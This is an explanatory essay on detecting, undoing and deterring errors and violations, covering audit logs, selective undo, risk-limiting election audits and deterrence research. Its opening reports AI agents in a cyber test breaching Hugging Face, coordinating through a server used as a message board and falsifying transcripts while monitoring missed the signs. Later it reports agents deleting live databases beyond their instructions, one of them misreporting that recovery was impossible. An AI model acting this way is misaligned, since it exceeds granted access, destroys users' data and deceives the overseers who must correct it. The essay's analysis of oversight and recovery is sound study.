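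They still defend using AI reviewers, because no human team could have covered this much material in six days. Checking by hand would have been more reliable for the few transcripts it reached, but it would have had the small-sample problem described in the previous section.

### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI controlled much of the evidence and part of the publication. It set the period to be examined and agreed seven questions with the investigators, and its staff selected the records. It could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general account of the scope and terms. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. This is narrower than the official period but close to what they examined in practice.

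One can fairly object that an investigation on these terms is not independent. Wijk and colleagues give this objection some support in a footnote, where they write that they knew their work might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They also changed some of the emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. They still stand by their substantive conclusions. They accepted no payment other than the free credits, and they say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond what the report notes. For example, OpenAI limited verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases.

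The investigators gain some credibility from having reported the falsified transcripts, which an account written to please OpenAI would probably have left out. The limits on the investigation's scope are more serious than the redactions. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. Hugging Face has published its own account of the attack on its systems, but on the other matters readers depend largely on OpenAI.

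METR had set out in July what an outside investigation of this kind should cover. The agreed questions left out three of METR's topics: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Investigators can't answer the second from transcripts alone, because transcripts show only what the agents did in the circumstances they met. Someone would have to run new tests, and OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model. On training, OpenAI says in its own report that attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure became more frequent during one of the training runs behind that model, but the outside investigators did not check this.

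They also made two detailed proposals to OpenAI, on 3 and 13 August, for the data they would need to judge whether their set was complete. OpenAI declined the first because it would have taken too long, and accepted most of the second after the shortage of transcripts became clear. A future investigation could save a lot of time by agreeing on a simple, open selection rule at the start.

ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others in the industry to study. Wider access would make the investigation less dependent on a single invited team. But the raw records contain working attack methods and other people's credentials, so OpenAI could not safely publish them in full.

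### Two early alerts and a late match

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the attack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning its research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic took the server down. After an alert the next day, staff found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the server, closed the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a series of signals during these weeks that the company missed or failed to act on.

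The formula in the previous section does not cover this kind of failure. In June, the monitoring tool recorded the activity, and staff reviewed it and recognised the message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the board existed or understand how much the communication between agents mattered.

Attributing the intrusion took records from both OpenAI and Hugging Face. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity on its own systems led OpenAI to an account at another company that the agents had used to store files. OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion,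 and its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. The match between the two sets of records is stronger evidence than a log from either company alone.

By then the attack had been over for a week. Most of its agents had stopped running on 12 July, and Hugging Face ended it the next day by cutting off the rest. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have paged its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The page could have prevented the breach only if the staff had then stopped the test, which they did not do after the alert of 27 June. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

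## When a detected error can be put right

Suppose a manager approves a payment of £400, but the company's invoice agent misreads the invoice and instructs the bank to pay £4,000. A clerk spots the difference in the log that afternoon. If the bank hasn't sent the money yet, the company can cancel the payment and restore the earlier state. If the payment emptied the account and wages went out late, the company can compensate its employees for any overdraft charges that result. It can also fix the cause by making the payment tool reject any amount that differs from the approved one.

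None of these corrections requires anyone to be guilty. The clerk can cancel the payment before anyone knows why it was wrong. To repair the cause, the company has to find out what happened, but it doesn't need to know whether anyone meant it. Kim (2014), in *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history*, lists administrators who set permissions wrongly and users who click through an installer among the causes of compromised computers, alongside attackers. Correction therefore also works for honest mistakes, which deterrence cannot prevent.

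Compensation can be nearly as good as restoring the earlier state, or much worse. The University of Washington course notes *undo & selective replay* give two examples. After the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, exchanges cancelled orders. Cancelling a trade gives each side back roughly what it had. After a data breach, the University of Maryland offered free credit monitoring, which helps people notice if someone borrows in their name but leaves the stolen data with the thief.

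### The reversal window

The reversal window is the time after an action during which its effects can still be undone. An organisation can restore the earlier state only if

time to detect the error + time to repair it ≤ reversal window

Suppose a hospital keeps each backup for 30 days and needs one day to restore a file. If staff review deletions every week, they will restore a wrongly deleted file within eight days. If they review deletions every 30 days, they may not find the error until day 30, too late to finish restoring the file before the last backup containing it is gone. The hospital could then still apologise, pay damages or change its procedures.

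How long a company has to recover a mistaken bank transfer depends largely on who receives the money. The company can usually cancel a scheduled payment until the bank sends it. Once an instant transfer has arrived, the sender's bank generally has to ask for it back. An honest supplier who was overpaid by £3,600 can return the money a month later, and the company loses little. A fraudster may move the money on within minutes. Lampson's claim in *Retroactive Security* that banks can undo almost any transaction is therefore more convincing for mistakes than for theft. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into sending a domestic transfer. The banks then bear the loss, and the fraudster may still have the money.

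Many systems only mark a deleted file's space as free, so a file without a backup may be recoverable until the system reuses that space, which could happen within minutes. With a backup, the file can be restored for as long as the organisation keeps a copy from before the error. That copy also has to be separate from the original, because a folder that synchronises with another computer will often delete the file there too, and an agent that can delete both the file and its backups can leave nothing to restore.

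Gmail's "undo send" feature holds a message for up to 30 seconds so that the sender can cancel it, but it cannot retrieve the message once it has left. After that, whether she can correct an error depends on what she sent. If she gave the wrong time for a meeting, a second email corrects the error as long as it arrives before the meeting. If she attached a patient's file, she can ask the recipient to delete it, but he may already have read it.

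If someone publishes a secret, the mistake can be fully undone only before an unauthorised person reads or copies it. After that, taking the page down only limits how many more people do so. A company can replace a leaked password, which prevents further use but doesn't reverse anything an intruder did in the meantime. A patient whose diagnosis leaks can't replace it, so the hospital can only compensate her and protect other patients better.

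### Removing one bad action and keeping the rest

Restoring even a good backup erases the legitimate work done since it was made. If an intruder breaks into a server on Monday and the administrator restores Sunday's backup on Friday, everyone loses that week's work. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) presented Retro, a Linux prototype that removed a past action and its consequences while keeping legitimate work.

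Retro takes periodic snapshots of the files and keeps a very detailed audit trail. For each action, the trail shows what it read and what it changed, so Retro can use it as a dependency graph, a map of which actions affected which others. In a simplified version of the paper's main example, an intruder called Eve adds an account for herself to the server's list of users. The administrator later adds an account for Alice to the same list, and Alice logs in and edits a document. Restoring the old list would remove both accounts. Retro instead works as follows:

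1. The administrator identifies Eve's change as the action to remove.
2. Retro restores the list from a snapshot that predates the change, and replaces the change in the graph with an action that writes nothing.
3. Retro looks for later actions that used the list. The command that added Alice read a version containing Eve, so Retro runs it again on the clean list. The new list contains Alice but not Eve.
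4. Alice's login also used the list, but only her own entry. That entry is the same as before, so Retro leaves her login and her document alone.
5. Retro continues forward in time until no affected actions remain.

The comparison in step 4 avoids most of the repair work. In the full example, Eve also installs malicious software and alters a program that other people use. Retro repaired 58 processes (running programs) and 75 files. Without the comparison, it would have had to repair 513 processes and 300 files, because almost everything on a computer depends indirectly on a few shared files.

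Running a command again does not always produce the same result. Linux gives each new user a number, and with Eve's account removed, rerunning the command that created Alice's account would have given her a different one. Retro would then have had to rerun everything Alice did under the old number. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues added a rule that tries the original number first. A designer has to anticipate such cases because the log records what happened but not which results should stay the same.

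The researchers tested Retro on ten scenarios: two attacks recorded on a decoy server, two designed to be difficult, and six from the paper on a competing system. One of those six began when an administrator chose a weak password, and another when an administrator installed the wrong browser plug-in. Retro repaired all ten. Six repairs needed no help, two needed someone to confirm that a login belonged to the attacker, and two needed users to redo some work by hand. These were small tests on a single machine, but they show that selective undo can work after both attacks and honest mistakes.

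Retro can't rerun anything that involves the outside world. If a user has seen a false list of files on her screen, Retro emails her the differences between what she saw and what she should have seen. If a program would now send different data over the network, the administrator can ignore the difference, send the data again, or redo the exchange by hand. In the hardest test, the attacker had replaced the program that handles remote logins. Every later login depended on it, and Retro couldn't rerun the users' own computers, so it prompted the administrator to redo each session. Kim and colleagues concede that this would be impractical on a real system. There, the administrator would mainly use the list of affected sessions to decide which files to check.

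Retro cannot directly undo a break-in once it has deleted the relevant logs, so the time available for reversal depends on how quickly the logs fill the disk. A website for submitting conference papers produced about 4 GB of log a day, so a 2 TB disk would hold more than a year of history. A server that constantly rebuilt the Linux kernel would fill the same disk in about two weeks. An intruder who knows about Retro can stay inactive until the logs are deleted. Recovery also depends on the core of the operating system and the log itself being uncompromised. On a single processor core, recording slowed the test workloads by 35% to 127%, although a spare core removed nearly all of the delay for the conference site.

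### Auditing an election before the result is final

Paper ballots allow an unusually strong form of correction because, if a machine miscounts them, officials still have the original evidence and a fixed period in which to recount it. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026) gives the timetable for the 3 November vote. Counties had to finish the audit by 19 November and certify their results by 23 November, so any error had to be found and corrected before the results became official.

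A risk-limiting audit checks a random sample of paper ballots and continues until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or officials have counted every ballot by hand. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, define the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit ends without a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. "Outcome" means who won, since exact totals are almost impossible to get right. With a 5% limit, if the reported winner is wrong, there is at least a 95% chance that the audit leads to a full count, which then replaces the reported result.

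Verified Voting's *Orange County, CA* (2020), a report on a pilot audit, sets out the steps of a method called BRAVO. Suppose there are two candidates, the reported winner has 60% of the vote, and the risk limit is 5%.

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. Draw a ballot at random and have people read it. The same ballot may come up again later.
3. If it shows a vote for the reported winner, multiply the score by 1.2, which is twice 60%. If it shows a vote for the loser, multiply by 0.8, which is twice 40%.
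4. If the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 0.05, stop and accept the result. Otherwise draw another ballot, or give up sampling and count everything by hand.

Here are some possible samples:

| Votes for the reported winner | Votes for the loser | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0 | 22.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.13 |
| 60 | 40 | 7.5 |
| 90 | 60 | 20.5 |

If the reported winner really has 60%, the audit will need about 150 ballots on average.

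To see where the 5% comes from, suppose the election was really a tie. Half the ballots multiply the score by 1.2 and half by 0.8, so the average multiplier is 1, and the average score over many audits stays at 1. If more than one audit in twenty reached 20, those audits alone would pull the average above 1. If the reported winner actually lost, the average multiplier is below 1, which makes a false confirmation even less likely. Stark (2022), in *ALPHA*, compares such a score to the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and may not borrow. The 5% covers the chance that the score ever reaches 20, so auditors can check it as often as they like.

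The risk limit is the maximum chance that an audit will fail to correct a wrong reported outcome, though people sometimes mistake it for the chance that the final result is wrong. If one reported outcome in a hundred were wrong, a 5% limit would leave at most one in 2,000 wrong after the audit. The limit holds whether a software bug, a badly configured machine or fraud caused the error, so nobody has to find the cause before correcting the outcome.

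A sample of 150 ballots is enough because the auditors are checking whether there are enough errors to change the winner, and a wide margin takes many errors to overturn. A sample this small could easily miss a single wrong ballot, just as it could miss a single violation in a log. For a similar method with a 10% limit, Lindeman and Stark expect to examine 120 ballots if the winner has 60% of the vote, 480 at 55%, and 3,860 at 52%. The number of voters hardly affects how many ballots must be examined. They calculate that about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots cast in California in 2008 could have confirmed Barack Obama's victory there.

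BRAVO can require unnecessary work when the reported percentages are wrong but the winner is right. If the winner actually had 52% of the vote instead of the reported 60%, the score would tend to shrink, and officials would probably count every ballot to confirm a correct result. Stark's newer method, ALPHA, updates its estimate of the winner's share as ballots are sampled and needs far fewer of them in such cases. With both methods, wrong percentages affect how many ballots officials check but not the risk limit.

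All of this depends on the paper ballots being intact. If someone has added, removed or altered ballots, even an accurate full hand count will count the wrong votes. Lindeman and Stark therefore want officials to check first that they have kept the ballots secure, and warn that the audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence that they have.

Machine-printed ballots are weaker evidence of what voters chose than hand-marked ballots, because many voters may not check the printout. In *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits*, Stark adds that when a voter does report an error, officials can't tell whether she or the machine made it. Georgia's voting machines print a readable list of choices and a QR code, which the scanner counts. CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026) reports that an audit of 4.2 million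 ballots found discrepancies in 204 ballot images, only 14 of them from machine-printed ballots. This is good evidence that the state counted the paper accurately, but it can't show that the machines printed what the voters chose.

Pennsylvania has run such audits since 2022. Its counties hand-count whole batches of ballots and compare the results with the machine totals. In the 2025 primary they checked 26 batches with more than 14,000 ballots and found no discrepancies, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Secretary of the Commonwealth Certifies 2025 Primary Election Results* (2025). This suggests that the count was accurate, but the audit didn't test how well the state would correct a wrong winner.

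The guarantee also covers only the contests that officials choose to audit. In November 2026, Pennsylvania's risk-limiting audit covered the race for governor. WPSU's *Midterms are officially over as Pennsylvania certifies results* (2026) reports that 30 votes out of 28,560 decided a race for the state House of Representatives, and Lancaster County held a separate recount in that race.

Correcting an error also requires someone to accept the audit's result. Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit that month, on a US Senate race with a margin of nearly 1.2 million votes. The election lawyer Cris Feldman did not expect the audit to change the outcome. In Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026), he says it matters more whether the people in office respect its findings.

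### Undo for AI agents

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar approach for AI agents. They argue that people find it hard to check code before it runs but can often judge the result. They call judging the result "post-facto validation". To make this safe enough, their open-source program GoEx offers a way to undo an action, and limits the possible damage when it can't be undone.

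GoEx undoes actions differently depending on where they take place. For commands to outside services, it keeps a table of actions and their opposites. If the table has no entry, GoEx asks the language model to write a reversing command and records whether it worked. The researchers want to let the model "be wrong at most once", but even one mistake can do serious harm if it deletes something important. Developers who need more certainty can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to commands they know how to reverse.

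GoEx has two ways to undo a database change. In the first, the model writes a reversing command, which GoEx tests on a small imitation of the database before use. This test may miss errors because the same model may write the command, its reversal and the imitation database, and a single misunderstanding could make all three wrong. In the second, the database holds the change open until the user accepts or rejects it. This is more reliable because it uses the database's own machinery, but it reduces performance, and other users may have to wait. It is also close to prevention, since the user decides before the change becomes permanent.

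GoEx handles files with Git, a program that stores earlier versions of them. Git tracks only the folder where it is set up, so GoEx keeps the agent inside that folder.

Some actions cannot be undone, and Patil and colleagues give sending an email as their example. For these, GoEx uses what they call damage confinement, which limits the agent's permissions. A user might let an agent read her email but not send any, or give it access to her messaging service but not her bank. The proposal therefore relies on prevention where undo is impossible. The version in the paper crudely decides which service the agent may use by looking for the service's name in the user's request. The paper does not measure how often the undo commands work or how well people judge results. Patil and colleagues also concede that for some tasks, such as writing an audit report, it may be better to check the process than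 the result.

Developers have since built undo into ordinary products. In September 2025, Anthropic added checkpoints to Claude Code, its programming agent. The program saves the code before each change so that a user can return to an earlier version. Checkpoints cover edits the agent makes with its editing tools, but not files it changes or deletes by running other commands. Anthropic advises people to keep using Git. STRATUS, a research system from the same year, uses agents to repair faults in cloud services. If a repair makes the service worse, STRATUS reverses it and tries another. Neither system can recall an email or reverse a payment.

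Selective undo in the style of Retro would be harder to apply to agents' work. Retro can rerun the command that added Alice and should get nearly the same result, but a language model may respond differently even to the same request. If an agent wrote a report from a file that later turned out to be false, an organisation could use the log to identify the report and have the agent rewrite it, but someone would have to check the new version.

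### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. He had told the agent not to make any more changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which contained records of executives and companies. The agent then told him he could not restore the data. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked.

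He recovered the data because Replit had kept an earlier state of the database that the deletion did not touch. If he had believed the agent, he might not have tried to restore the data while he still could. An agent's account of what is possible after an error is weak evidence, and trying the restore function takes little effort. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate the databases that developers use for testing from the live ones, which would address a cause of the error.

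In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was running in the programming tool Cursor, on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It hit a problem with login details in a test environment and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, using an access key it had found in an unrelated file. Railway stored the customer's backups in the same volume as the live data, so a single command deleted both within seconds.

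Crane noticed the deletion quickly, but this didn't help him restore the data. The newest separate backup he could find was three months old. PocketOS restored that version and began reconstructing the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails stored by other companies. A few days later, Railway recovered the deleted data from disaster backups that it kept separately and that customers could not access. Railway also changed the command so that it no longer deletes data immediately, which gives customers time to reverse a mistake.

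In both cases the owner found the error almost at once, and recovery depended on a copy that the agent's command could not reach. Crane had not known that Railway's copy existed, so he could not have relied on it in his planning. The recovery also did not undo all the harm. On the weekend after the deletion, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of their bookings.

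## What makes detection deter people and organisations

A doctor can invent an emergency to read her former husband's file. The audit log deters her only if she expects to lose more by opening the file than she gains.

### When a violation pays

Economists usually start from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. It treats offenders as people who weigh costs against benefits. In the simplest version, a calculating actor commits a violation when

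gain > probability of a sanction × size of the sanction

Suppose an employee gains 100 from a violation, keeps the gain even if her employer finds out, and faces a sanction of 500. She can expect to come out ahead only if the chance of a sanction is below 100/500, or 20%. At 10% her expected loss is 50, which is less than her gain, and at 30% it is 150, which is more.

In the inspection game described earlier, the threshold would be 100/600, or about 17%, because the employee lost her gain when an audit caught her. The correct formula depends on whether a violator who is caught can keep the gain.

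Now suppose the employer can impose a sanction of at most 80, perhaps because employment law limits it or because the employee has no more money to lose. Even if detection and the sanction are certain, she gains 100 and loses 80, for a net gain of 20 each time, so a better log or a faster review would not deter her. The employer would have to raise the sanction above 100 or find a way to recover the gain. If it could recover the gain, a sanction of 80 would deter her once its probability passed 100/180, or about 56%.

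The probability in the formula is the chance of a sanction, which can be much lower than the chance of detection. *Deterrence*, by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, explains that in criminal cases the police have to catch the offender, a prosecutor has to bring charges, a court has to convict, and a sanction has to follow. An employer's process has similar steps. Suppose an employer detects every violation, can prove who was responsible in half the cases, and imposes the sanction in 30% of those. The chance of a sanction is then 1 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%, and the expected loss is 75. This is less than the gain of 100, even though detection is certain and the sanction is five times the gain.

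Delay can weaken a sanction too. Someone who values money 20% less for each year she has to wait will treat a fine of 500 due in two years as a fine of 320 today, which raises the threshold from 20% to about 31%. Delay also gives people time to leave, so a contractor whose job ends in March may not care about an audit in June. But Nagin points out that the effect of delay is less clear for punishments other than fines, because a person may reasonably want to get an unpleasant experience over with. Researchers have studied delay much less than certainty or severity, partly because it is hard to measure.

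The formula also leaves out people's attitudes to risk. A cautious employee may comply when the chance of a sanction is only 10%, while one who enjoys taking risks may break the same rule at 25%.

### Actual and perceived risk

An employee decides whether to break a rule based on how likely she thinks a sanction is. She will break it if she believes the chance is 10%, even if it is actually 30%, and she will comply if she believes the chance is 30%, even if it is actually 5%. An organisation can therefore deter people for a while by exaggerating its audits, but the effect is likely to fade as they see colleagues get away with violations.

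A survey of 303 employees at a large Taiwanese hospital gives some support to the idea that deterrence depends partly on how people perceive sanctions (Kuo, Talley and Cheng, 2019, *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*). Employees who thought sanctions were more certain or more severe expressed a stronger intention to follow the privacy rules. This is weak evidence about behaviour, because the survey did not measure whether anyone opened records improperly. It also went only to departments that were willing to take part.

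A change in perceived risk may also be too small to change behaviour. Nagin describes a study of young American men who had reached the age at which adult courts would try them. On average, their estimate of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points. The study found no convincing change in the crimes they reported committing.

### Finding the right person to sanction

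Attribution means establishing which person, organisation or system is responsible for an action. A log often identifies only an account, which several people may use. Suppose four nurses share a login, and one of them gains 100 by opening a file she isn't allowed to see. The hospital is certain to detect the violation but can't tell who committed it, so it fines one of the four 500 at random. Each nurse, innocent or not, has an expected loss of 125, which is more than the violator gains. If eight nurses share the login, the expected loss falls to 62.50, which is less than she gains.

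Sanctions against innocent people also weaken deterrence by making compliance less worthwhile. Suppose an employer sanctions 30% of the people who break a rule and, because of false alarms, 15% of those who follow it. Breaking the rule then raises an employee's chance of a sanction by only 15 percentage points. At 500 per sanction, that adds 75 to her expected loss, which is less than the 100 she gains by breaking the rule. A subpostmaster who expected Horizon to record false shortfalls whatever he did had less to gain from honest bookkeeping than the Post Office assumed.

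When an organisation commits a violation, the sanction may not reach the person who made the decision. A manager might earn a bonus of 100 by skipping a safety check, and the company might later be fined 500 for it. The company is worse off, but the manager is still ahead unless the company passes some of the cost on to her. To do that, it needs its own record of who decided to skip the check.

### A definition of punishment that doesn't need a name

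Joan Feigenbaum, Aaron Jaggard and Rebecca Wright developed a formal definition of punishment that does not require anyone to identify the violator. Under this definition, a violation leads to punishment if the violator ends up worse off than if he had not committed the violation. The definition treats what happens as a sequence of events and uses a utility function to measure how much the violator benefits from each sequence.

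In one of their examples, Bob steals a rare book from a shop. He then crashes his car into his mailbox, sells the book for $5,000, and wins $10,000 in a lottery. To tell whether a court's fine leaves him worse off than if he hadn't stolen the book, one removes the theft and everything it caused from the sequence. This removes the sale but leaves the crash and the lottery win, so if Bob cares only about money, the fine has to exceed $5,000. A $3,000 fine would be a sanction but would not count as punishment, because he would still be $2,000 ahead. The employee who gains 100 and pays 80 is in the same position.

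The loss must also result from the violation. If Bob goes to prison a year later for stealing a car, he is probably worse off than before he took the book, but nobody has punished him for taking it.

Feigenbaum and her colleagues use an auction to show how punishment can work without identification. Each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The rule is that bidders must bid what the item is worth to them. Suppose a painting is worth 100 to a bidder, but she bids 130 and her closest rival bids 120. She wins, pays 120 and is 20 worse off. If she had followed the rule, she would have lost the auction and kept her money. Nobody else knows what the painting is worth to her, so nobody else can tell that she broke the rule. The researchers call this automatic punishment, as opposed to mediated punishment, which requires someone to respond to the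 violation.

Audit trails rely almost entirely on mediated punishment, since reading a patient's file does not by itself harm the reader. Someone has to notice the violation, but may not need to know the violator's name. For example, a website can close an anonymous seller's account, which takes away the good reviews attached to it. If the seller had no reviews and can open another account in a minute, he loses almost nothing.

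Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright call an actor accountable if there is any positive probability that a violation leads, or could lead, to punishment. Accountability in this sense does not guarantee deterrence. A 1% chance of losing 500 meets the definition, but it won't stop someone who stands to gain 100.

### Certainty and severity

Research on crime suggests that an organisation would be making a mistake if it saved money by auditing a tenth as often and punishing ten times as harshly. The two approaches are equivalent in Becker's formula, where a 2% chance of losing 5,000 counts the same as a 20% chance of losing 500.

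The usual reference on deterrence is Nagin's 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*. The US National Institute of Justice summarised it for policymakers in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which calls the certainty of being caught a "vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". In a later chapter, Nagin specifies that the evidence concerns the certainty of being caught, not the certainty of the legal consequences that follow. In *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), Chalfin and McCrary are more cautious and consider the overall evidence for deterrence mixed, but they also find much more evidence that crime responds to police than to the severity of sanctions.

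In one randomised experiment that Nagin describes, police roughly doubled patrols at some high-crime places, and calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Harsher sentences have had less consistent effects. Penalties in Florida increase sharply at 18, when offenders move to the adult courts, but a careful study found almost no drop in offending at that age. In California, people with two convictions for serious or violent felonies faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rates were about 20% lower than those of a similar group with one such conviction, but the cost of the long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit.

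The certainty of being caught may matter more than the severity of the punishment because someone who is arrested can lose friends, a job or the respect of his family, whatever sentence follows. Another reason, according to the US Office of Justice Programs, is that criminals know little about the sanctions for specific crimes, and a penalty can't deter people who haven't heard of it.

Most research on severity compares the deterrent effect of long prison sentences with that of even longer ones, so it doesn't show that detection works without any sanction. Nagin makes this point with an experiment in which the imminent threat of even a short time in jail led many people to pay their overdue court fines. He concludes that the consequence needn't be harsh, but it has to be unpleasant enough to outweigh the benefit of breaking the rule.

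The research on certainty also gives audit trails only indirect support. Nagin thinks police deter crime mainly as sentinels, whose visible presence discourages people from offending. He finds only limited evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters others. When German forces arrested the entire Danish police in September 1944, street robbery rose sharply, while crimes such as fraud changed less. People who misuse patient records have more in common with fraudsters than with robbers, so findings about street patrols may not apply to them. But the audit trail records their account name each time they open a file, so they should be easier to catch afterwards than a robber who has fled. Whether this deters people has to be tested in studies of audits and monitoring.

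### A warning email in a hospital

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) tested how hospital employees respond when told that their unauthorised access has been detected. From January to July 2018, the monitoring system at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 employees who had opened the records of patients they were not treating. The hospital emailed 219 of them the same night. The email said the hospital had identified them as opening a patient's record without a known work-related purpose, and that unauthorised access was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no message.

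| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
| Further violations | 4 | 326 |

The hospital logged and flagged the first violation in both groups, so better detection can't explain the difference. Of the 225 employees who were flagged but not warned, two in five improperly opened records again, more than three times each on average. The email reduced repeat violations because recipients learned from it that someone had noticed the first one.

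It is less clear why the email worked. Some employees probably feared for their jobs, but others may not have known the rule. The hospital forbids staff to open the records of relatives, friends and colleagues without written authorisation, and a nurse who checks her mother's test results may think she is doing nothing wrong. Of the 326 further violations, 313 involved the same patient as the employee's first violation, which would fit employees following the care of people they know. If employees stopped because the email explained the rule, it corrected a mistake rather than deterring them.

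The hospital also suspended disciplinary action during the trial, then disciplined all the offenders it had identified. The paper doesn't report whether employees knew about the suspension, and those who received the email could reasonably expect consequences. The trial therefore tested a warning backed by a possible sanction, so it doesn't show that detection deters without sanctions.

The trial also can't show whether monitoring deters a first violation, because all 444 employees had already opened a record improperly despite the log. It did not include colleagues who may have been curious about a patient but decided not to look.

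Jiang and colleagues call the trial "nonrandomized" but also say the 219 employees were "randomly selected", without explaining how. Whoever chose them might have picked people who were less likely to reoffend. Chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 2% against 40%, but a clear account of how the employees were selected would make the result much more convincing. The methods section also contains a sentence about comparing hospitals' Medicaid costs, which seems to belong to a different study.

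Nick Culbertson, one of the paper's three authors, worked at Protenus, a company that sells software for monitoring access to patient records, so he had a commercial interest in the result. The trial covered a single hospital for seven months, and employees flagged in July had at most a few weeks to reoffend. The warning probably does reduce repeat violations, but other hospitals shouldn't count on the 95% reduction the paper reports. They could test the warning themselves at little cost.

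### Repeated audits in Brazil

Mayors in Brazil learned about the risk of an audit from experience. Since 2003, the federal comptroller's office has chosen municipalities by public lottery and audited how they spend federal money. It sends 10 to 15 auditors for one or two weeks to check accounts, inspect building work and verify that public services exist. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, auditing some more than once.

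Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used these repeat audits as an experiment, comparing municipalities on their first audit with others that had been audited before. The lottery chose both groups, and both had faced the same chance of a new audit. Corruption was about 8% lower in the municipalities with an earlier audit.

A past audit did not make another one more likely, so a perfectly informed mayor would have had no reason to change his behaviour. But mayors didn't know how often the government would hold audit lotteries, and Avis and colleagues argue that being audited made the risk of another audit seem higher. The effect on neighbours supports this explanation. In municipalities with local media, where mayors were most likely to hear about audits elsewhere, each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5%.

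An audit also raised the likelihood of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, by 20%. Avis and colleagues used a model of how mayors and voters behave to separate the possible causes of the fall in corruption. They attribute 72% of the fall to mayors' fear of legal consequences, and much less to fear of losing an election or to voters replacing corrupt mayors. The 8% fall in corruption comes directly from comparing randomly chosen municipalities, while the 72% share also depends on the model's assumptions.

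In simulations with the same model, a 10% increase in the chance of an audit reduced corruption by 14.6% among mayors in their first term and by 9.3% among those in their second. A 10% increase in legal costs reduced it by about 9.8%. Harsher penalties therefore look almost as useful here as more likely audits, unlike in the research on crime. This may be because the consequences Brazilian mayors faced were already mild. But the model assumes that mayors weigh the expected consequences of corruption, so its simulations can't test whether they do.

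Auditors record only the corruption they find, so recorded corruption would also fall if mayors merely learned to hide it better after an audit. Avis and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. They also found no reduction in irregularities that they classified as mismanagement, as one would expect if the audits worked through deterrence.

Municipal bureaucrats responded less to the same audits than mayors did. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim found a short-run improvement only in management practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities, where it lasted four years. This surprised them because Brazilian law provides for severe sanctions against corrupt bureaucrats too.

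An 8% reduction also leaves most of the problem in place. Avis and colleagues estimate from a sample of audit reports that about 30% of the audited money had been diverted. But a past audit is a fairly weak treatment, since it changes only what a mayor believes about the future. In 2009, the comptroller's office tried a stronger one, telling 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. Avis and colleagues report that this raised the audit risk by about 20 percentage points, and that the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

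### Certain audits in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, made the audit certain. His experiment covered 608 villages on Java, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 for its project. The villagers elected a team to buy the materials, hire workers and account for the money. A team could steal by reporting more gravel than it bought, or by claiming wages for people who had worked for free.

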